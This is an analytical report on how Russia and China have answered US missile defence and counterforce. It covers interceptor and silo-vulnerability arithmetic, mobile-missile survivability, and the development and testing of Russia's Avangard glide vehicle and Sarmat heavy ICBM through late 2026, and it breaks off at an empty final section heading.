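# How Russia and China have answered US missile defence and counterforce

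## Second strikes, missile defence and counterforce

In June 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which since 1972 had barred it and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. It has since built interceptors in Alaska and California, and better missiles and sensors have made it much more able to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before launch. Russia has since developed new kinds of delivery system, including a manoeuvring glide vehicle and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which its leaders present as an answer to US missile defence. China kept a small nuclear force for decades and then began to enlarge it. *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence* (Reif, 2026) gives roughly 200 operational warheads in 2020 and a US projection of about 1,000 by 2030.

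Analysts disagree about how far these programmes are responses to US forces, partly because announcing a weapon, having it ready to fire, and improving a retaliatory strike with it are often treated as the same thing. A weapon can be in service and still add little to retaliation if older missiles would have got through anyway. Judging how much a weapon adds requires understanding how retaliation works and how an enemy might stop it.

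### Why a surviving force deters

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has suffered a nuclear attack. It is secure if enough weapons would survive the attack and reach their targets. A government facing an enemy with a secure second strike gains nothing by attacking first, however large its own arsenal, since it would lose its cities in return. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, attributes this to the physical properties of nuclear weapons. They are small and so easy to hide, hard to stop in flight, and so destructive that an attacker who misses a handful has failed.

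Theorists disagree about how certain retaliation must be to deter an attack. Press writes that some think even a small chance of losing a couple of cities will stop any rational government. Others hold that retaliation must be assured, because deterrence has to work in the middle of a war and against an enraged or desperate enemy. Nearly all nuclear-armed governments have planned their forces to assure retaliation. China was the exception for years, but Press thinks it no longer is.

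Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. Damage limitation means using counterforce, missile defence or both to reduce the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do. A state would have nuclear superiority if it could strike first and suffer little enough in return to gain from it. Damage limitation is long-standing US policy. Reif, a former Pentagon official, says a fixed element of US strategy is the capacity to reduce, as far as practicable, an adversary's ability to use nuclear weapons once deterrence has failed.

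A state that can limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war can still be deterred. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (mutual assured destruction), Glaser and Fetter (2016) discuss a 1960s memorandum in which the US defence secretary considered a first strike and missile defences that would together cut American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. The memorandum concluded that the Soviet Union would then have lost its deterrent. Glaser and Fetter think this is probably wrong, and ask what a president would do if it meant 10 million deaths but not if it meant 120 million. But if a war already looks likely to turn nuclear, the leader must weigh the possibility of suffering a full first strike against the certainty of suffering a weakened second one, which would plainly kill fewer people. A capability far too weak to make war attractive can therefore still create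 pressure to strike first in a crisis.

The threshold for "meaningful" damage limitation is a matter of judgement, and Glaser and Fetter give a range. The low end is ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities, which McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, called "a disaster beyond history". The high end is the equivalent of forty one-megaton bombs, which would kill about a fifth of the US population. In the 1960s the Pentagon estimated that a comparable toll in the Soviet Union would take 200 such bombs, but its estimates included blast but not fire.

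### Where an interceptor can meet a warhead

An ICBM is a land-based ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 km, fired from a silo or a mobile launcher. Its engines burn for the first three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space under gravity alone, climbing to about 1,200 km before it falls back. Some missiles carry multiple warheads (MIRVs) and send each to its own target. The whole flight takes about half an hour, including about 20 minutes of coasting and about one minute of re-entry through the atmosphere.

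A midcourse interceptor is a defensive missile that hits warheads while they coast. The US version releases a small "kill vehicle", which steers into the warhead's path and destroys it by the force of the collision. Glaser and Fetter put these encounters at altitudes of 100 to 1,000 km. The long coast gives the defender time and a predictable path. But in a vacuum a light balloon keeps pace with a heavy warhead, so the defender has to pick the warhead out of a cloud of decoys, debris and spent rocket parts.

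A glide vehicle avoids most of the zone in space where midcourse interceptors work. A rocket carries it up and releases it, and it then flies and turns within the upper atmosphere, mostly below 100 km, where those interceptors cannot follow. Ground radars detect it late because the curve of the Earth hides low-flying objects, and its turns leave the defender unsure where it will strike. Short-range interceptors near the target could still engage it as it dives, though each battery protects only a small area. According to Defense Daily's *GAO Warns MDA Faces Big Technical Challenges For Hypersonic Defense*, officials of the US Missile Defense Agency told government auditors that a full defence against such vehicles would require entirely new interceptors and a new network of sensors, some of them in space.

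In fractional orbital bombardment, a rocket places a warhead in low orbit, and a braking engine brings it down before it completes a circuit. The Soviet Union kept a small force of these weapons from 1969 to 1983. An ordinary missile from Russia or China approaches the United States from the north, where US radars and interceptors are positioned to meet it, but an orbital weapon can travel the longer way around the Earth and arrive from the south. The warhead's altitude alone does not put it out of a midcourse interceptor's reach. However, the defender needs sensors that cover the southern approach, and learns the target only when the braking engine fires, a few minutes before impact. The weapon carries a smaller payload than an ordinary ballistic missile because reaching orbit takes more energy.

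### Counting the warheads that get through

Suppose a state owns N warheads, a share s of them survives an enemy's first strike, and a share r of the survivors launches and flies properly. The number that reaches the enemy's defences is

N × s × r

If an attacker destroys 90% of a state's 100 warheads and 80% of the rest work, 8 warheads reach the attacker's defences (100 × 0.1 × 0.8). The attacker has 44 interceptors and fires four at each warhead, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of a hit. Each warhead therefore has a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of getting past all four, so on average 0.5 of the 8 get through. If the state starts with 600 warheads instead, 48 reach the defences after the same losses. The attacker has enough interceptors to engage only 11 of them, so the other 37 are unopposed and about 38 get through in total.

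| Warheads that get through | State with 100 warheads | State with 600 warheads |
|---|---|---|
| No first strike, no defence | 80 | 480 |
| Defence only | 70 | 470 |
| First strike only | 8 | 48 |
| First strike and defence | 0.5 | 38 |

The interceptors can stop about ten warheads. That hardly matters to a state that can launch eighty, but a successful first strike would leave it with fewer than ten. Russian and Chinese planners can therefore regard a small missile defence as dangerous even though it would be useless against a full attack by either country. Press similarly argues that recent improvements in US defences will not produce an impenetrable shield but do erode what remains of a force after a disarming strike.

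The example makes the attacker's position look too favourable in several ways. An average of 0.5 still leaves a chance of about 40% that at least one warhead gets through, and one is enough to destroy a city. If each interceptor hits only 30% of the time, the figure Glaser and Fetter use, the average rises from 0.5 to almost 2. The calculation also treats the four shots as independent, but if the same decoy fools all of them, firing more interceptors doesn't help. Against the larger force, however, the defender could do somewhat better by firing one interceptor at each of 44 warheads. That would stop 22 and let 26 through, but it would not reliably defend any particular city.

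Glaser and Fetter worked through such a case for China in 2016. They assumed that 25 mobile missiles survive a US attack and that 80% of them work, which leaves 20 warheads heading for the United States. If the United States fires two interceptors at each warhead, and each interceptor has a 30% chance of hitting, about ten warheads get through. If China also uses decoys and attacks the radars that guide the interceptors, most of the 20 get through.

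The possible replies change different parts of this calculation. Building more warheads raises N, while hiding missiles or launching them sooner raises s. A glide vehicle or a better decoy only improves the chance of getting through the defence, so it does not help if the missile is destroyed in its silo.

### From the ABM Treaty to 44 interceptors

The ABM Treaty rested on this logic. It let each side defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, while the United States defended a missile field in North Dakota but shut the site down in 1976, within months of completing it. Because both countries remained open to retaliation, neither had to build extra missiles to overwhelm the other's defences.

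Ronald Reagan challenged the arrangement in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for weapons that would attack missiles in every phase of flight, which the United States never built. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, which favours a much larger defence, recalls that the plan was meant to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The George W. Bush administration had a narrower aim when it gave notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the administration wanted freedom to build defences against "rogue states", not against Russia. Vladimir Putin reacted mildly at the time, saying that Russia had long had an effective means of overcoming missile defences and that the US decision did not threaten its security. By 2018 he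 was citing the withdrawal as the reason Russia needed new strategic weapons.

The United States placed the first interceptors of its Ground-based Midcourse Defense system in silos in 2004. The system links them to sensors on land, at sea and in space. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* counted 44 interceptors in 2021, with 40 at Fort Greely in Alaska and four at Vandenberg in California. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026), published in March, still lists 44, and testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) in April described the present homeland defence as a single layer of these interceptors. A replacement interceptor is in development, but Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, reports that motor problems have delayed it by eighteen months. Golden Dome, the far more ambitious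 shield that Donald Trump announced in 2025, would add further layers.

The test record is mixed. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defence, counts 12 hits in 21 tests between 1999 and 2023, or 57%, according to Puresource News. In March 2019 the Missile Defense Agency fired two interceptors at one ICBM-class target for the first time, and Defense Daily's *GAO Sees MDA Improvements But Still Wary Of NGI* reports that the test succeeded. The United States designed the system to stop a few single-warhead missiles from North Korea or Iran that carry no serious decoys, and a hit rate near one half would be respectable for that task. Four shots with a 50% chance each give a 94% chance of stopping a warhead, just above the official goal of 90%.

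The same figures mean much less against Russia or China. Glaser and Fetter write that a capable opponent could disguise warheads as decoys, or cool and shape them so that infrared sensors and radars barely detect them. It could use conventional weapons to bomb the forward radars, which are the best able to tell warheads from decoys. It could also explode a nuclear weapon in space. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km would ionise a region 440 km across, and early-warning radars could not accurately track anything behind it. Glaser and Fetter conclude that a midcourse defence effective against such an opponent is extremely unlikely. No flight test has pitted the system against an opponent of that kind, so the tests do not contradict this conclusion.

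The United States could also add interceptors quickly by using ships. The US Navy's Aegis destroyers and cruisers carry smaller interceptors, and the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2025) describes their work as regional defence against countries such as Iran and North Korea. On 16 November 2020, however, the destroyer USS John Finn used one of them, the SM-3 Block IIA, to destroy an ICBM-class target in the Pacific. Four years earlier, Glaser and Fetter had argued that this interceptor, which reaches about 4.5 km per second, was too slow to catch a Chinese ICBM from a ship near China's coast. That would take more than 5.5 km per second, or more than 7 if China based its missiles further inland. The 2020 test does not refute their calculation, because the ship was waiting near Hawaii, in the area it was meant to protect, and did not have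 to chase a missile as it climbed away. But it did show that ships could be used near the area they defend. Press adds that the newest naval radars are 35 times more sensitive than their predecessors, so in his view a few ships could cover an area the size of the United States. One successful test is weak evidence for a national defence, but Russian and Chinese planners sizing their forces for the 2040s would still find it hard to ignore.

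### Accuracy and the hardened silo

A concrete silo protects a missile from any explosion that is not very close. Whether a warhead destroys it depends on two distances. The lethal radius is how near the explosion must be, and grows with the power of the warhead. The accuracy is the median miss distance, meaning that half of all shots land closer than this and half land further away. If shots scatter evenly around the target in the usual bell-curve pattern, the probability of a kill is

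P = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius/accuracy)²)

When the lethal radius equals the miss distance, the exponent is 1 and P is 50%. Halving the miss distance doubles the ratio and raises the exponent to 4, which increases P to 94%. Yield matters much less than accuracy because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. Press notes that a missile that becomes twice as accurate can be just as effective against a silo with one-eighth the yield.

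The main case that this has changed the nuclear balance comes from the US political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who published it in 2017 as *The New Era of Counterforce* and summarise it in *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*. In 1985 a warhead from the best US ICBM had a 54% chance of destroying a Soviet silo, and a warhead from a submarine less than 10%. Now the figures are about 75% and 80%. Lieber and Press's 2017 policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the submarine figure at about 90%.

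These numbers follow from the formula once malfunctions are included. Press assumes a warhead of 335 kilotons and a silo that withstands 3,000 pounds of pressure per square inch, which implies a lethal radius of about 234 metres. With the 1985 miss distance of 183 metres, P is 68%, or 54% if one missile in five malfunctions. With the present 120 metres, P is 93%, or 74% with the same malfunction rate. The main limit is therefore now reliability rather than accuracy, as Lieber and Press say. As a remedy, they point out that US launch centres and submarines can already reassign a failed missile's target to another missile within minutes, though they do not know whether US war plans use this ability.

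More accuracy also eases the old problem of fratricide, in which one attacking warhead destroys the next. Warheads aimed at the same silo must arrive at least three to five seconds apart, or the first explosion wrecks the second warhead. After six to eight seconds a dust cloud rises, and its particles can destroy an incoming warhead. Planners could therefore fit in two warheads per silo and gained little from a third. Lieber and Press argue that the cloud protects a silo only after a near miss, because a missile that breaks down on the way raises no dust at the target and a direct hit destroys the silo. Near misses are now rare, so planners can send a third or fourth warhead as insurance against breakdowns.

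The improved fuze on US submarine warheads also makes silos easier to destroy. A warhead comes down at a slant, so one that is going to overshoot passes above the silo first. An older fuze would let it explode too far beyond. The new fuze measures the warhead's height late in its flight, compares it with the planned path and adjusts the moment of explosion, earlier for an overshoot and later for a shot that would fall short. The warhead is no better aimed, but it explodes nearer the silo. Press equates the gain with a 40% improvement in accuracy, an effective miss distance of around 60 metres. According to Lieber and Press, more than half of US submarine warheads were too weak to attack silos without the fuze, and the fuze more than doubles the fleet's counterforce capability. It also brings the threat closer, since a submarine can fire from nearby and from an unexpected direction.

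In their most striking result, a model attack on 200 silos with two warheads for each would have left 42 silos standing in 1985 but could destroy all of them in 2018. The 1985 figure follows from a 54% kill probability per warhead, which gives each silo a 21% chance of surviving both. The published kill probabilities alone don't produce the 2018 result. Two warheads at 75% each would leave about 12 silos, and even the 96% that Press gives for a two-warhead attack would leave eight. Destroying all 200 depends on extra warheads or on the rapid replacement of failed missiles. If even eight silos survived and each held a missile with several warheads, the attacker could lose well over ten cities, which is Glaser and Fetter's lower threshold.

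Lieber and Press say these results come from a targeting model and warn that real attacks would depend on intelligence, skill and the victim's reaction. The formula also omits many other factors. Leitenberg (2026), in a history of US counterforce planning, lists bias among the constraints that planners have faced. Bias is an error that shifts every shot in the same direction, so a missile with a small scatter can still miss consistently, and a second warhead with the same bias does not help. Nobody has tested a large salvo over the polar routes such an attack would use. Still, few critics deny that silos have become much easier to destroy. Glaser and Fetter, who oppose a damage-limitation strategy, estimated that ten submarine missiles or forty land-based ones would have left China with at most one or two of the roughly 20 silo-based missiles it had in 2016.

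### Missiles that move

Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accept the technical point about silos but question its importance. In a 2018 letter, they observed that only Russia and the United States then kept a large share of their weapons in silos, though China's new silo fields have since changed this. They added that both countries had known of the weakness for decades, which was why they also put weapons on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers. The argument for a new era of counterforce must then rest on the ability to find hidden weapons, such as those on submarines and mobile launchers.

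In the 1991 Gulf War, US aircraft flew about 1,000 sorties against some 30 mobile launchers in Iraq without one confirmed kill, and Iraq fired 88 missiles. Many analysts concluded that mobile missiles are safe. Glaser and Fetter think comparing Iraq with China misleads in both directions. China is far larger and much better defended. But its DF-31A missile weighs ten times as much as an Iraqi Scud, travels with a convoy of support vehicles and keeps to paved roads, and a nuclear warhead can destroy it without a direct hit. A single weapon is enough for a launcher that US sensors have located and that stays parked for more than half an hour. Destroying a launcher moving along a highway would take between a few and a dozen nuclear warheads, so destroying 25 such launchers might take 100 to 300.

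Sensors have improved greatly since 1991. Lieber and Press calculated that existing radar satellites could image the roads around North Korea's missile bases at least every 90 minutes, and that drones could watch the country's whole road network continuously. Ground sensors hidden near junctions and intercepted signals provide more data, which software sorts, increasingly with AI. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Long and Green used the historical record to argue that the United States had considerable success tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, and that scholars have overrated the safety of both.

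The North Korean result does not carry over to Russia or China. Lieber and Press concede this in a footnote, as Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88*, a broadly favourable assessment. Glaser and Fetter estimated that radar coverage of China's deployment areas would have cost at least $100 billion, and China could counter it with decoys, tunnels, mountain roads and jamming. Small imaging satellites at about $100,000 apiece would make hiding harder for China, although they cannot see through cloud or darkness. Carr and MacDonald's sharpest criticism is of the method: a list of improving sensors covers only the seekers, and nobody can judge who is winning without studying the hiders equally carefully. Lieber and Press answered that hiding is still possible but has become much harder, and that rich countries will do it better than poor ones. This is a weaker claim than the talk of a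 new era suggests, and it implies that Russia and China, which have money and large territories, are the hardest cases for their argument.

The two sides also disagree about submarines. Saperstein holds that no foreseeable sensor will threaten the missiles at sea. Lieber and Press reply that at times in the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet submarine on patrol with long-range nuclear missiles. In *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that this work offers no valid technical basis for doubting the safety of US submarines. They may well be right, but their objection leaves open whether Russian and Chinese submarines, which have to evade the US Navy, are equally safe. Secrecy prevents a confident answer, and Ludvik describes this part of the case as partly speculative.

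Conventional US cruise missiles and guided bombs can also destroy radars, bridges, tunnel mouths and aircraft shelters. Lieber and Press believe that these weapons can now destroy most kinds of counterforce target, a claim Carr and MacDonald find too broad to accept without support. The possibility worries planners because an effective conventional option would remove one of the restraints on a first strike. Ludvik notes that in past crises, governments that thought about attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons strongly preferred to do it without using their own.

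### What a threatened state can do

Glaser and Fetter argue that the outcome depends mostly on the weaker side. If China sends its mobile missiles into the field early in a crisis, can fire them from unprepared sites and keeps its command system working, enough will survive and get through. If it neglects any of these, US damage limitation could be much more effective. They expected China to take the necessary steps and advised the United States to give up damage limitation. Green and Long replied that damage limitation is far more feasible than this in a long arms race, and useful to US strategy. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, agrees with Glaser and Fetter, arguing that both Russian and Chinese forces will stay survivable enough to defeat any attempt at meaningful damage limitation. The numbers both sides used are now out of date. Glaser and Fetter counted about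 45 Chinese missiles able to reach US cities in 2016 and expected somewhat more than 100 by 2030, while Reif now counts more than 300 new silos.

Outsiders know least about the command system. A missile that survives but never receives an order adds nothing to retaliation. Glaser and Fetter write that a state can protect itself by moving its leaders and their communications around, or by authorising officers in advance to fire if contact fails, though this raises the risk that one of them fires without cause. It can also plan to launch on warning, firing its missiles after detecting an attack but before the attack lands.

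Launch on warning invalidates the calculation about silos, because the missiles are gone before the attacking warheads arrive. It is also cheap, since it saves missiles the state already owns. Von Hippel (2017), in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, objects to the pursuit of counterforce largely because a better US ability to destroy missiles on the ground gives opponents a stronger incentive to fire early, and early-warning systems make mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for US missiles, and in 1995 Russian operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from a US submarine. A missile fired from the waters off Norway reaches Moscow in about ten minutes, during which Russia's leaders would have to receive the warning, decide whether to believe it and order a launch.

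## Russia's Avangard glide vehicle and Sarmat heavy missile

On 1 March 2018 Vladimir Putin used his annual address to parliament to present a set of new strategic weapons, with films and animations of each. In *Russia's Invincible Weapons*, Cooper lists six in the order Putin gave them: the heavy ICBM Sarmat, a nuclear-powered cruise missile (Burevestnik), a nuclear-powered undersea drone (Poseidon), the air-launched missile Kinzhal, the glide vehicle Avangard, and a laser whose purpose Putin did not explain. According to TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*, Putin asked what Russia had done about US missile defence "apart from protests and warnings", and answered that it had worked on new weapons ever since the United States left the ABM Treaty. He said Western governments had ignored Russia's objections and told them to "listen now".

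Putin advertised Avangard and Sarmat mainly for their ability to get past defences, but two less famous items in his speech concerned the survival of Russia's missiles. The first was the ring of early-warning radars. In the transcript annotated by RFE/RL, *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, he says that Russia has repaired the "huge holes" the Soviet collapse left in it. The second was the Peresvet laser. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the laser now accompanies at least five divisions of mobile missiles and may be meant to blind satellites looking for them.

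### From Albatross to Avangard

Avangard grew out of Albatross, a Soviet project of the mid-1980s that was a reply to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. Designers at NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a missile bureau outside Moscow, wanted a warhead that would leave space early, glide through the upper atmosphere and dodge interceptors. They flew experimental vehicles in 1990, but the work nearly stopped when the Soviet Union collapsed. Test flights resumed in the early 2000s. After one of them, during a large exercise in February 2004, General Yuri Baluyevsky told reporters that Russia had flown a craft able to change course and height at hypersonic speed (more than five times the speed of sound).

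More tests followed in the 2010s, and several failed. In December 2018 Putin watched a successful flight from the Dombarovsky missile base, in the southern Urals, to the Kura test range in Kamchatka. Russian officials said the vehicle had reached 27 times the speed of sound. A year later the defence ministry announced that the first Avangards were on combat duty, the Russian term for armed and ready to fire.

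Avangard is launched on a much older rocket, the SS-19, a silo-based ICBM that entered service in 1980 with six warheads and that Russia had already taken off duty. Kristensen and colleagues count two regiments of converted missiles at Dombarovsky. The first completed its rearmament in 2021 and the second reportedly did so in 2023, although satellite images from March 2026 still showed workers laying cables there. *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (Liang, 2026) puts the number of active missiles at 12. Avangard is therefore deployed, though part of the force may not yet be fully operational.

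### How gliding works

A glide vehicle's flight begins like an ICBM's. A rocket accelerates it to about 7 km per second, on a flatter path than usual, and releases it near the edge of the atmosphere. The vehicle falls until the air is dense enough to give it lift, then pulls out of the dive and glides a long way at a height of tens of kilometres. It turns by banking, like an aircraft, and finally dives at its target.

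It needs surprisingly little lift at first. An object moving at 7.9 km per second just above the atmosphere would be in orbit and would need none. At a lower speed v, in km per second, the share of its weight that lift must carry is

1 − (v/7.9)²

This comes to about a fifth at 7 km per second and three-fifths at 5. The vehicle pays for its lift with drag, so it slows down, needs more lift, and slows down faster. How far it travels while slowing from v₁ to v₂ depends on its ratio of lift to drag:

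distance = 3,200 km × (lift/drag) × ln[(1 − (v₂/7.9)²) / (1 − (v₁/7.9)²)]

No outsider knows Avangard's lift-to-drag ratio. Analysts usually infer a ratio of about 2.6 for the HTV-2, a glider that the United States tested in 2010 and 2011. At that ratio, a vehicle that starts at 7 km per second covers about 8,500 km before slowing to 5 km per second, which is most of the way from Dombarovsky to Washington. If it starts at 6 km per second, it covers only about 2,900 km, so an intercontinental glider needs an ICBM to launch it.

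The glider's flight path defeats midcourse interceptors in several ways, most basically by keeping the glider too low. An interceptor's kill vehicle cannot work in air thick enough to hold up a glider, because it has no wings, steers with small thrusters, and relies on an infrared sensor that needs the cold, clear background of space.

The defender also loses the predictable path of a coasting warhead, which allows it to launch an interceptor toward a meeting point many minutes ahead. In the ten minutes an interceptor might need to get there, a glider moving at 6 km per second travels 3,600 km. If the glider banks at 45 degrees, it can turn 10 degrees in about four minutes and end the ten minutes nearly 500 km from where the defender expected it.

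Radar coverage is the remaining difficulty. A ground radar can in principle detect a warhead at the top of its arc, 1,200 km up, from about 4,000 km away, but it can detect a glider at 50 km only from about 800 km away, which leaves the defender little more than two minutes. Satellites give earlier warning, because their infrared sensors detect the rocket's launch and a glider is hot enough for suitable satellites to follow. But the defender lacks a track precise enough to guide an interceptor, and an interceptor that could use it.

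Compared with an ordinary warhead, a glider must withstand heat for longer, loses more speed and takes up more of the missile's payload. Putin said in 2018 that Avangard's surface reaches 1,600 to 2,000 °C. An ordinary warhead endures about a minute of re-entry, whereas a glider has to survive in the atmosphere for twenty minutes or more while keeping its shape well enough to steer. The ordinary warhead also keeps its speed until re-entry, while the glider slows throughout its glide, and slows faster when it turns. In a 45-degree bank it needs 41% more lift, which produces 41% more drag. The heat shield, lifting body and controls also add weight. An SS-19 used to carry six warheads, but it carries only one Avangard.

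### What twelve gliders add to a second strike

Twelve SS-19s could carry 72 ordinary warheads but can carry only 12 Avangard gliders. Even if no interceptor can stop a glider, the switch helps Russia get more warheads through only if US defences would have stopped more than five out of every six ordinary ones.

Suppose again that each interceptor has a 50% chance of a hit. Two interceptors per warhead would let a quarter of the warheads through, which is too many for the defender, while three would let through an eighth. The United States would therefore need three per warhead, and its 44 interceptors could engage only 14 warheads. If 80% of the surviving Russian warheads work, Avangard is the better use of those twelve missiles only when no more than about 18 warheads survive. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, including some 704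 for its submarines, so a US first strike would have to destroy 99% of the total to reach that point.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to Avangard. Russia had retired the SS-19, so the realistic alternative to twelve gliders may have been twelve empty silos. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, also limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, fewer than Russia's missiles could carry. Under such a limit, replacing six warheads with one frees five for use on other missiles. A few gliders could also serve a specialised purpose, such as destroying the radars that guide US interceptors so that ordinary warheads could get through.

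Expanding the defence to 1,000 interceptors of the same quality would also raise the threshold from 14 arriving warheads to more than 300. A Russian planner might well worry about a force of that size in the 2040s. Avangard makes more sense as insurance against a future US defence than as a response to the current one.

Avangard does nothing to protect its missiles before launch, and their twelve silos are in known positions. Press's figures imply that a US submarine warhead has a 74% chance of destroying a silo. At that rate, two warheads aimed at each silo would leave, on average, fewer than one of the twelve intact.

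### What Sarmat is supposed to do

Sarmat, a liquid-fuelled missile weighing more than 200 tonnes, is meant to replace the Soviet Voevoda, which NATO calls the SS-18 or "Satan". About 40 Voevodas remain, at Dombarovsky and at Uzhur in Siberia. Russia urgently needs to replace them because they date from 1988 and came from a factory in Dnipro, in what is now Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists expects 46 Sarmats in all.

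Russian claims about Sarmat's payload vary. RussianSpaceWeb cites 2011 information pointing to ten warheads of 550 kilotons each, and other accounts give 15 or 16. Kristensen and colleagues think the operational load will probably be close to the Voevoda's, at up to ten warheads plus decoys. In May 2026 Putin said that Sarmat's total yield was more than four times that of any Western counterpart. Ten 550-kiloton warheads total 5.5 megatons. That is far more than four times the yield of the single warhead on a US land-based missile, but only about one and a half times that of a Trident submarine missile with a full load of eight 455-kiloton warheads.

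The spare lifting power is useful for decoys. In 2022, Russian state television showed the Voevoda's warhead carrier, which had room for 14 objects in two tiers. Since Russia declared only ten warheads under an earlier treaty, Kristensen and colleagues believe the other four places are for decoys. A heavy missile can also carry heavier decoys, some of which would keep imitating a warhead after the air has stripped away light balloons. Decoys are another way to get past a midcourse interceptor, and unlike gliding, they don't require giving up five warheads out of six.

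WHYY's *Putin says Russia has new nuclear weapons that can’t be intercepted* (2018) reports that Putin also said Sarmat's "short active flight path", or boost phase, would make it harder to intercept. A missile is an attractive target for interceptors in orbit while its engines burn, because it is bright, slow and still carrying all its warheads and decoys. An orbital interceptor that covers 4 km per second can reach 720 km in three minutes but only 480 km in two. The area it can guard is proportional to the square of that distance, so cutting the burn from three minutes to two would more than double the number of interceptors needed in orbit. Russia has not published a burn time for Sarmat. The United States has no such interceptors in service, so the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium treats the shorter boost as preparation for future defences.

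Russia claims that Sarmat can attack the United States from the south. In 2018 an animation showed the missile flying over the southern hemisphere and approaching from the side that US radars and interceptors do not face. In May 2026 Putin said it had a range of more than 35,000 km on a "suborbital" path. That figure makes sense only if it refers to the southern route, since the shortest path from Uzhur to Washington is about 9,500 km and the long way round the Earth is about 30,500 km. The usual Western estimate of Sarmat's range is 18,000 km, which is ample for the northern route but far too short for the southern one.

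To fly the long southern route, Sarmat would have to carry fewer warheads and come close to orbital speed, which is in effect fractional orbital bombardment. Putin added that the suborbital path doubles the missile's accuracy, which is hard to believe because a longer flight normally gives guidance errors more time to grow. Russia has demonstrated neither the route nor the accuracy. The two successful test flights both ended at Kura, and the longer covered only about 6,000 km. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the Voevoda missile family was long credited with the same southern route. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the extreme range matters more for publicity than for operations.

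### Two successes in five flights

Russia first planned to bring Sarmat into service in 2018. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) reports that Russia planned three test launches for 2021, reduced them to one, and then postponed that one to 2022. When that flight succeeded, the head of the Russian space agency promised at least three more the same year, but none took place. Sarmat has now had five known launches.

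| Date | Launch site | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Plesetsk, northern Russia | Success |
| February 2023 | Plesetsk | Probable failure, according to US officials |
| September 2024 | Plesetsk | Explosion that destroyed the test silo |
| November 2025 | Dombarovsky | Failure: the missile tumbled and caught fire within seconds |
| 12 May 2026 | Dombarovsky | Success |

There may have been another failure in October 2023, but no reliable source has confirmed it. Russia did not identify the missile that crashed in November 2025. Analysts identified it as Sarmat by elimination. The video shows a missile thrown out of its silo before the engine lights, which rules out the SS-19, and Russia has not test-fired a Voevoda for more than a decade. RUSI's *Russia’s Sarmat Test Failure* links the 2024 explosion to a possible propulsion fault, and in the 2025 video the first-stage engine visibly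 fails about seven seconds into flight.

Two successes in five flights is a poor basis for trusting a missile. If Sarmat worked 80% of the time, the chance of two or fewer successes in five would be about 6%. This is only a rough guide, because engineers correct faults between flights and the 2026 missile is presumably better than the 2023 one. But one success since the last failure isn't enough to show that it is better. The Arms Control Association's *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM* points out that the Soviet Union flew the Voevoda successfully 20 times before deploying it.

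Russian officials' announcements about Sarmat were well ahead of its testing. In April 2021 Putin promised a full Sarmat regiment by the end of 2022. In September 2023 the new head of the space agency said the missile was already on combat duty, but a month later Putin conceded that some paperwork remained. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, describes leaked documents that may explain part of the gap. They indicate that in October 2022 the design bureau ordered a factory to rush missile components to Uzhur to meet Putin's deadline. The shipment left without the official accounting papers, and the missile was listed as "unaccounted for" for almost a year. Russia was also short of the special railway wagons that carry the missile. The documents come from Dallas Analytics, a Ukrainian firm with an obvious interest in embarrassing Russia, though their account is consistent with the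 slow progress visible in satellite images.

In March 2026, Kristensen and colleagues judged from satellite images that work on all six silos of the first Uzhur regiment was well advanced, but that none yet held a Sarmat on combat duty. After the May test, the commander of Russia's missile forces told Putin the regiment would go on duty by the end of the year.

The best evidence that this is happening comes from a November 2026 analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, summarised in *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026). An image of Uzhur from 6 June shows a loading vehicle beside a silo, with its platform upright and no missile section on it. Nearby are what looks like the protective cover from a missile section and a crane of a type that Russian crews have used to install warheads.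 The missile itself is not visible, but the IISS infers that a crew had probably just lowered a Sarmat into the silo and may have fitted its payload.

If that is right, Russia loaded the missile less than a month after its second successful flight, although it has normally required three before putting an ICBM into service. It may still be trying to complete the third. An image from 22 October shows new activity at the Dombarovsky test silo, which could mean that a launch had already happened or was being prepared. Militarnyi's *Russia Prepares for Another Test of the Sarmat Intercontinental Missile* (2026) interprets warnings to pilots covering Dombarovsky and Kura as a sign of a launch between 8 and 10 December. As of early December 2026, one or a few Sarmats are probably in silos at Uzhur, and Russia has not announced that the regiment is on duty.

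### Heavy missiles in fixed silos

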